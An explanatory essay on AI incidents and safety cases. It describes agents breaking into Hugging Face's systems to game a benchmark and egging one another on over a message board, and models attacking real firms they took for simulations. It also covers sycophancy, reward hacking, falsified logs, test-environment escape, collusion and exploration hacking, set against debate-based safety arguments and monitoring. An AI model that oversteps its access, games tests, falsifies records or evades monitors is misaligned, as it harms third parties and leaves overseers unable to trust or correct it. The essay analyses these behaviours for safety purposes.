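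The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users had tried it and liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it. OpenAI later thought that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. More training on the same ratings would probably have made the problem worse. OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because it still had the previous version and because users recognised the flattery.

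### Putting values on the two quantities

| Incident | From act to developer's discovery | From act to correction | Scale before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | At most 5 days for Hugging Face's repairs, 9 for OpenAI's containment | About 17,600 actions |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | About 87 days until repairs were under way | One agent, for about an hour |
| Earliest Claude incident | 12 to 16 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks | Six runs across all three incidents |
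| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | About 5 days | Probably hundreds of millions of replies |

Christiano's k counts decisions rather than days, so the GPT-4o correction was by far the slowest in the table, although it took only five days. The damage was limited because most replies could do little harm. The attack on Hugging Face involved thousands of times fewer actions, but it was over before OpenAI knew about it. When a whole episode happens within the delay before correction, the bound does not rule out losing everything at stake in it.

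The table also leaves out retraining. Christiano's k runs until training on the earlier decisions takes effect, but in each of these cases the first correction was to repair a system, stop a test or restore an old model. Retraining a model to remove the behavior takes longer, and the developers then have to check that it worked.

Anthropic's three cases weakly suggest that newer training helps. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models, continued in all four runs after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but rejected the idea, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that the environment was staged. Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from these cases, because they were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Mythos 5 also did real harm because it mistook a real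 environment for a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test.

The harm per decision is harder to estimate, because ρ is the largest difference any output could make, and an incident shows only the difference one output did make. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and could probably have destroyed or altered far more than they did, but they were pursuing a test score. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later analysis, was struck that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent with the same access and a different aim could have caused much greater losses, so the observed harm is only a lower limit on ρ.

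A single decision by a system can also have wider effects than intended. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed when it took the step that exposed the company's systems.

Only a few of the 17,600 actions seem to have mattered much. OpenAI's timeline lists five main steps against Hugging Face, although each probably took several actions. A random 1% audit would usually miss five isolated bad actions, but here it would have sampled about 176 actions, many of which would have looked like an attack. The agents' failed attempts and preparations made the attack much easier to notice.

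These cases also show that developers can badly misjudge the stakes. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it believed this was true, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests had left the connection open. With the connection closed, a break-in would have harmed only fictional companies. That a setting is low-stakes is therefore an empirical claim about a particular use, and developers have to check it again whenever they change the system's access.

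Developers also have to measure the delay, including the time people take to respond. Monitoring software had flagged suspicious activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's message to Services Australia sat unread for a day and a half. After the attack, OpenAI began requiring staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

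A later case suggests that delays have shortened but not disappeared. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested the claim. If it is right, detection took minutes instead of weeks, but the response still missed the 30-minute limit if the alert was in the most severe class.

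### How small cheats can lead to a break-in

Reward hacking, in which models game test scores, is a more persistent diffuse failure than flattery. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes it as a common problem that affects all current frontier language models. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. A single shortcut slightly inflates a score and does little other damage. OpenAI has fixed the vast majority of the shortcuts it has observed, but new ones keep appearing.

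In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later found in reviews that complex cheating, including searches for hidden files and evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in its cybersecurity tests.

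The cheating was concentrated in the hardest tasks. Before the attack, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible to solve in the intended way, though the test's designers had not meant them to be. An average cheating rate across all tasks would have hidden how differently the agents behaved when honest work could not succeed.

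OpenAI says that the agents' search for solutions online was a primary motive, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Removing answer keys from the internet would help with the first motive but not the second. On either account, the agents broke into another company's systems for the sake of a score, and OpenAI says that their efforts did not raise it.

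If OpenAI is right about the role of training, a habit that did a little harm each time in one setting contributed to a serious breach in another. That is a reason for developers to care about small cheats even when each is harmless. However, the evidence is limited to one case and a cautious statement about its cause.

### What the record of incidents leaves out

Incidents show that a kind of failure can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will. Anthropic's count is unusually informative because it includes the number of runs searched. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. However, four of the six came from the same scenario and hit the same company. If those four count as one event, there are three events in total, and the 95% range for the rate is roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. This range applies only to cybersecurity tests in which the model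 had instructions to attack something.

None of these runs caused a catastrophe, but if they are independent, the 3/n rule still allows a rate of up to about one catastrophe in 47,000 similar runs.

In the Hugging Face case, the assumption of independence failed badly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board, where they influenced one another's decisions. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent told it to go ahead. In all, 700 agents joined the same attack, which a failure rate measured on isolated agents would not have predicted.

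We also can't apply these rates to released products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But a product may run far more than a hundred times as often as a test, so it could still produce more failures in total.

The number of known incidents depends on who is looking and what they count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its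 agents and was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for more incidents. The count may rise because agents are behaving worse or because people are searching harder, and the totals alone don't show which.

The observed delays probably also underestimate how long discovery takes, because they come only from incidents that someone has found. If an agent did something in June 2026 that nobody discovers for two years, that delay is missing from the table. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing in up to three months.

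Diffuse failures are even easier to miss. Flattery was obvious to many users who received it, but slightly misleading research results might never prompt a complaint or an alert, so their absence from the record is very weak evidence that they are rare.

Even complete logs may not establish what happened. The agents in the Hugging Face attack researched ways to falsify records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

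METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Two teams searching the same records separately could also estimate how many incidents both had missed. Suppose one team finds 40 incidents, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents. If the searches are independent and all incidents are equally easy to find, it has probably found about half of all incidents, so the total is around 100. The teams have found 70 between them, which leaves about 30 that both missed. This estimate would still exclude any failure that neither team could recognise.

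## A safety argument that combines proof, experiment and a count of bad actions

Developers can't wait for incidents to show whether a new system is safe, so they have to argue that it is before they use it. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers make this argument in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context.

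UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines a safety argument for an AI research agent slightly more capable than people. It combines proofs about debate, experiments on human judges and a count of how many bad actions a catastrophe would require. Its authors describe it as the first detailed sketch of a safety case whose central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. Parts of the argument depend on research that nobody has done yet, and the authors wrote the sketch partly to find out which missing results matter most.

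### The agent and its surroundings

The company in the sketch uses two copies of the same AI system. One copy, the oracle, discusses research ideas with the developers but can't run code. The other is an agent that runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. The developers send the agent a question, let it work for about 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. Each run replaces one or two weeks of human work. The developers reset the data centre afterwards.

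The developers train a "checker" version of the model to assess the paper. The checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps against random mistakes in judging, but a flaw that the judge never notices would pass every debate.

The agent can harm the outside world by producing false research, hiding malicious code in its output, or escaping from the data centre. The sketch works through only the false research case. The oracle needs a separate argument because it could manipulate the staff or give them misleading advice. The developers would also have to show that the two copies can't secretly work together.

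### What supports each claim

The argument has four main claims. Here, ε' is the share of cases the system gets wrong at the end of training, and ε is the slightly larger share that developers allow once it is in use.

| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached the intended equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that suitable debaters exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | Assurance that the model did not avoid better strategies |
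| In that equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a share ε' of cases | A proof that debate matches a much more expensive process, and experiments on human judges | Support for stability, and evidence on questions without an answer key |
| Online training keeps the error rate below ε in use | Learning theory, and checks that retraining works as planned | A proof for neural networks |
| An error rate of ε is too low for a catastrophe | Threat modelling and a calculation | Evidence that errors do not cluster or add up across runs |

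An equilibrium is a state in which neither debater can raise its expected reward by changing how it plays. Developers can see when training has settled, but it may have settled on mediocre play that small changes don't improve. There is only weak evidence that ordinary training would find the right equilibrium. Algorithms can quickly solve related games that are small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is too large for that. The system may also have learned things from experience that would take an enormous number of steps to turn into explicit arguments.

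The authors think the main danger at this stage is exploration hacking, which nobody yet knows how to rule out. They call this judgement "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They also assume that the system can't use knowledge of how its weights will change to steer its own training, because the sketch covers only systems that are not extremely superhuman.

The claim about mistakes needs an indirect argument because developers can't check the answers themselves. This argument uses a hypothetical process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each branch. M would take far too much computation to run. Debate follows a single branch, and the hope is that skilled debaters choose the branch that matters. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, although the players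 never try the alternatives.

Developers then need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M. The sketch expected this proof to come from prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published later in 2025. Their corrected theorem proves part of this, for stable arguments and on average over questions.

M also has to be right most of the time, which is harder to show. Some good research decisions rest on judgement that researchers can't easily defend step by step. A dishonest debater could give a term different meanings in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw only one part wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this, though some other forms of debate do.

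The human judges are another weak point. Trial debates can measure their errors only on questions with known answers, and nobody knows how much systematic error is too much. To save time, the developers would train a model to imitate the judges, but that model might misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps to help the system it is judging. The authors expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

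The claim about online training needs less new evidence if the stakes are low. Debate covers every answer and action in use, with the same reward as before, so the system faces the same pressure to be right. Developers have to show that they retrain often enough, that the updates reach every copy, and that the agent can't switch off the training. The claim relies on Christiano's regret bound, which is still a conjecture for neural networks.

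### Counting the bad actions

Even if the other claims hold, a share ε of the agent's actions will be wrong. These errors are not assumed to be trivial. Training removes errors that the judge can recognise, so a scheming model might do harm only where the judge can't see it. Nobody yet knows where those places are or how much damage an error there would do.

The authors therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it, and that all the errors may serve the same plan. Under this assumption, only the number of errors limits the damage. Z is the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and the agent must not be able to take that many.

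Specialists estimate Z through threat modelling, working out how an agent could cause the harm. For instance, an agent that wanted to hide a dangerous flaw in a training method might have to falsify the results, change the code so that a rerun gives the same results, and write an explanation that survives every debate. The estimate depends on the specialists' imagination, and if they overlook a plan that takes only two actions, their estimate will be too high.

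Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of its actions are bad, which is one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least Z bad actions is

1 − Σ C(1000, i) × 0.001^i × 0.999^(1000−i), summed from i = 0 to Z − 1,

where C(1000, i) is the number of ways to choose i actions out of 1,000.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | One run, 0.1% error rate | One run, 1% error rate | 20 runs whose errors add up, 0.1% error rate |
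|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 97% | more than 99.9% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 54% | 99.5% |

If a catastrophe takes ten bad actions, the risk in one run looks negligible, but the result is very sensitive to the error rate. Suppose the developers are 99% sure that the rate is 0.1% and think there is a 1% chance that it is really 1%. The chance of ten bad actions is then about one in 185, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%. The authors recommend using a probability distribution for the error rate, ε, instead of a single value, which would make this uncertainty explicit.

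Longer runs have the same effect as a higher error rate. With 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least ten bad actions is again 54%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that earlier tests had not captured.

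Retraining can also reduce Z. If online training makes the agent more capable, the agent may find ways to do the same harm in fewer steps. A fall in Z from ten to five would raise the risk in one run from one in nine million to about one in 275, even if the error rate stayed the same. Developers would therefore have to repeat the threat modelling as the system improves.

A developer would also have to decide what counts as one action, which the paper lists as an open question. It could be each command the agent runs or each complete experiment. The choice changes the number of actions, the error rate and Z, and the calculation is meaningful only if all three use the same unit.

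### When errors add up or come together

The calculation for one run is useful only if errors from different runs can't combine. If 20 runs are separate, the chance that any of them contains ten bad actions is about one in 460,000. If their errors add up, the agent takes 20 bad actions on average, and the chance of reaching ten is over 99%.

Resetting the data centre is supposed to keep the runs separate, but the paper acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without exchanging messages, if each reasons that the others will make the same choice. Developers can also be wrong about whether their agents are able to communicate, as the message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026 shows. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are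 supposed to be isolated from. This tests the isolation directly, although a failure to make contact shows only that those models didn't find a way.

The agent's papers also connect its runs. A reset erases the agent's files, but the developers keep its results and use them to decide what to do next. Twenty papers slightly biased in the same direction could lead to a bad decision, even if no run had information about the others. The authors recognise the danger that statements can mislead without being false. Debating the agent's actions while it works reduces this risk somewhat, and in 2025 they were developing an approach they call "unexploitable search" to deal with errors that look innocent individually.

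Coordination between bad actions would make the calculation wrong even within a single run. Suppose nine runs in ten contain no bad actions and the tenth contains ten. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of ten bad actions in a run is 10% rather than one in nine million. An agent might behave this way if it acted only when it saw a good opportunity, because a plan that needs ten steps would achieve nothing if the agent stopped after three.

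If a run averages one bad action, the chance of ten or more is at most 10%, because a higher chance would push the average above one. This limit holds even if the errors aren't independent. In general, the chance of at least Z bad actions is at most nε/Z, where n is the number of actions in a run and ε is the error rate per action. With n = 1,000 and Z = 10, developers would need an error rate below one in 100 million to bring this limit below one in a million.

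The figure of one in nine million therefore combines a pessimistic assumption about how much harm each error does with an optimistic one about when errors occur. An agent that can make its errors serve one plan can probably choose to make them in the same run. Developers who want to use the smaller figure need separate evidence that errors are independent, which a low average error rate doesn't provide.

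The calculation also assumes that the company follows its own procedure, and the authors suggest that outsiders check this regularly. In practice, a safeguard can be missing for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes misuse filters that were inactive for 11 months, although that lapse did not involve online training.

### Why the loss grows with use

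Counting to Z treats every outcome as either acceptable or unacceptable. For harm that comes in degrees, the authors suggest adding a term to Christiano's bound, so that the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most

O(ρk√T + ρε'T),

where ρ is the stakes per decision, k the latency and T the number of decisions. The first term is the cost of mistakes that retraining has yet to correct. The second is the cost of mistakes that remain because the debate game itself rewards them. There are about ε'T of these, and each can cost up to ρ.

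More training doesn't reduce the second term, because the training objective is the source of the error. Suppose each decision is worth 1, ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε' is 0.1%. Ignoring constant factors, the two terms grow as follows.

| Decisions (T) | Loss before retraining catches up (ρk√T) | Loss from a flawed objective (ρε'T) | Total as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10.1% |
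| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 10 million | 0.11% |

The share of value lost levels off at 0.1% instead of falling towards zero. A company that gets a thousand units of benefit for each unit of harm may accept this. But if the errors add up to a single outcome and ten are enough to cause it, the expected number of errors reaches ten after 10,000 decisions.

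### What fails when a few actions are enough

In a high-stakes setting, the claim that the error rate is too low to cause a catastrophe fails by definition. If one bad action is enough, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of taking at least one in a run of 1,000 actions. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would require an error rate of about one in a million.

The claim about online training also fails, because the harm comes before the correction. The claims about the equilibrium and its error rate can still be true, but they cover only the model's behavior on its training inputs.

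One of the authors' two ideas for extending the argument is to apply something like online training to actions that the agent is only considering. The agent would propose many candidate actions, and debate would assess them before the agent carried any of them out, so developers could correct the model in time. Generating more candidates might also reduce the loss. If each candidate had an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, two would both be bad only once in a million times. However, candidates from the same model may share a flaw, and someone still has to recognise the good one. The authors think this approach might repair the claim about online training but would only partly repair the claim about the stakes.

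The other idea is to reuse evidence from the earlier claims. A method for finding situations where the model would behave differently could expose exploration hacking. It might also let developers create training data that closely resembles real use, which would reduce distribution shift. The paper adds that a proven limit on the error rate should in practice make people more confident that the model is broadly aligned. People may also judge severe errors most reliably, which would leave only minor ones.

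This last hope is plausible for a model that makes honest mistakes, but it assumes too much for a deceptively aligned model, which has a reason to look for severe errors that people miss. The authors say they are far from confident in either idea.

They also conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques, even in a low-stakes setting, and that developers will need much better techniques before they can rely on it. They suggest combining it with other evidence, such as tests that give the model a chance to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. Several flawed arguments can together support a conclusion well, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and also exploits its judges would weaken both the tests and the debate argument.

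### How developers argue for safety in 2026

Anthropic's reports distinguish failures that take few actions from those that take many, and they do so more clearly than OpenAI's guidelines. Anthropic (2025) distinguished diffuse from targeted sabotage in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and the same distinction appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, and in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. One pathway, planting a backdoor in code, could take only a few actions.

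Much of the evidence applies to both kinds of failure. The February report draws on training incentives, alignment tests, experience with earlier models, and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) adds monitoring of the training process and an assessment of relevant abilities, including keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively. These abilities matter most for concentrated failures, since a model that can't keep a secret will probably be detected before it carries out a plan.

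The evidence about diffuse failures seems weaker. According to *Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report* (SolaScript, 2026), a blog post about the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic regards monitoring as weak protection against diffuse sandbagging and relies mainly on evidence that the model has no tendency to behave that way. If this summary is accurate, the case depends on alignment tests, which a model may recognise, and on people's ability to notice slightly misleading work.

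METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence against frequent or conspicuous failures. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage of Anthropic's own research, which the public never sees, or about a model waiting for a rare opportunity.

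In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A single rating can't show whether the added risk comes from failures that take few actions or many.

OpenAI groups its guidelines by type of safeguard instead of by the number of harmful actions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The guidelines cover this kind of training but not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training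 AI models safer*.

The recommended measures bear on the two kinds of failure in different ways:

- Developers should review training data and penalise models that game their tests. This addresses small cheats, which are mostly a diffuse problem, although OpenAI suspects that such cheats also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.
- Developers should attack their own test environments to find ways out, and store records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them. Containment matters most for concentrated failures, because one escape may be enough.
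- Live monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible and pause a run automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. This reduces the latency before correction, but only for actions that the monitor recognises.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require a person outside the training team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. The dissenting report could reveal an overlooked plan that would make Z smaller, if its writer thinks of it.

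By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. It also acknowledged that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it trains and tests models, so it depends heavily on isolating them and restricting what they can do. The Institute's sketch also needs isolation to keep the stakes low, but it relies on training to limit the error rate.

An older OpenAI document, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), comes closer to the distinction between high and low stakes. It lists five criteria for the dangerous abilities OpenAI tracks most closely, and one is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". Concentrated failures fit "instantaneous", while a slow decline would qualify only if nobody could reverse it. The framework put deliberate underperformance, the ability behind diffuse sandbagging, in a separate category for risks that needed more research.

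In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI called for companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they improve. Better monitoring would do more to catch an agent that copies its own weights than to reveal misleading research.
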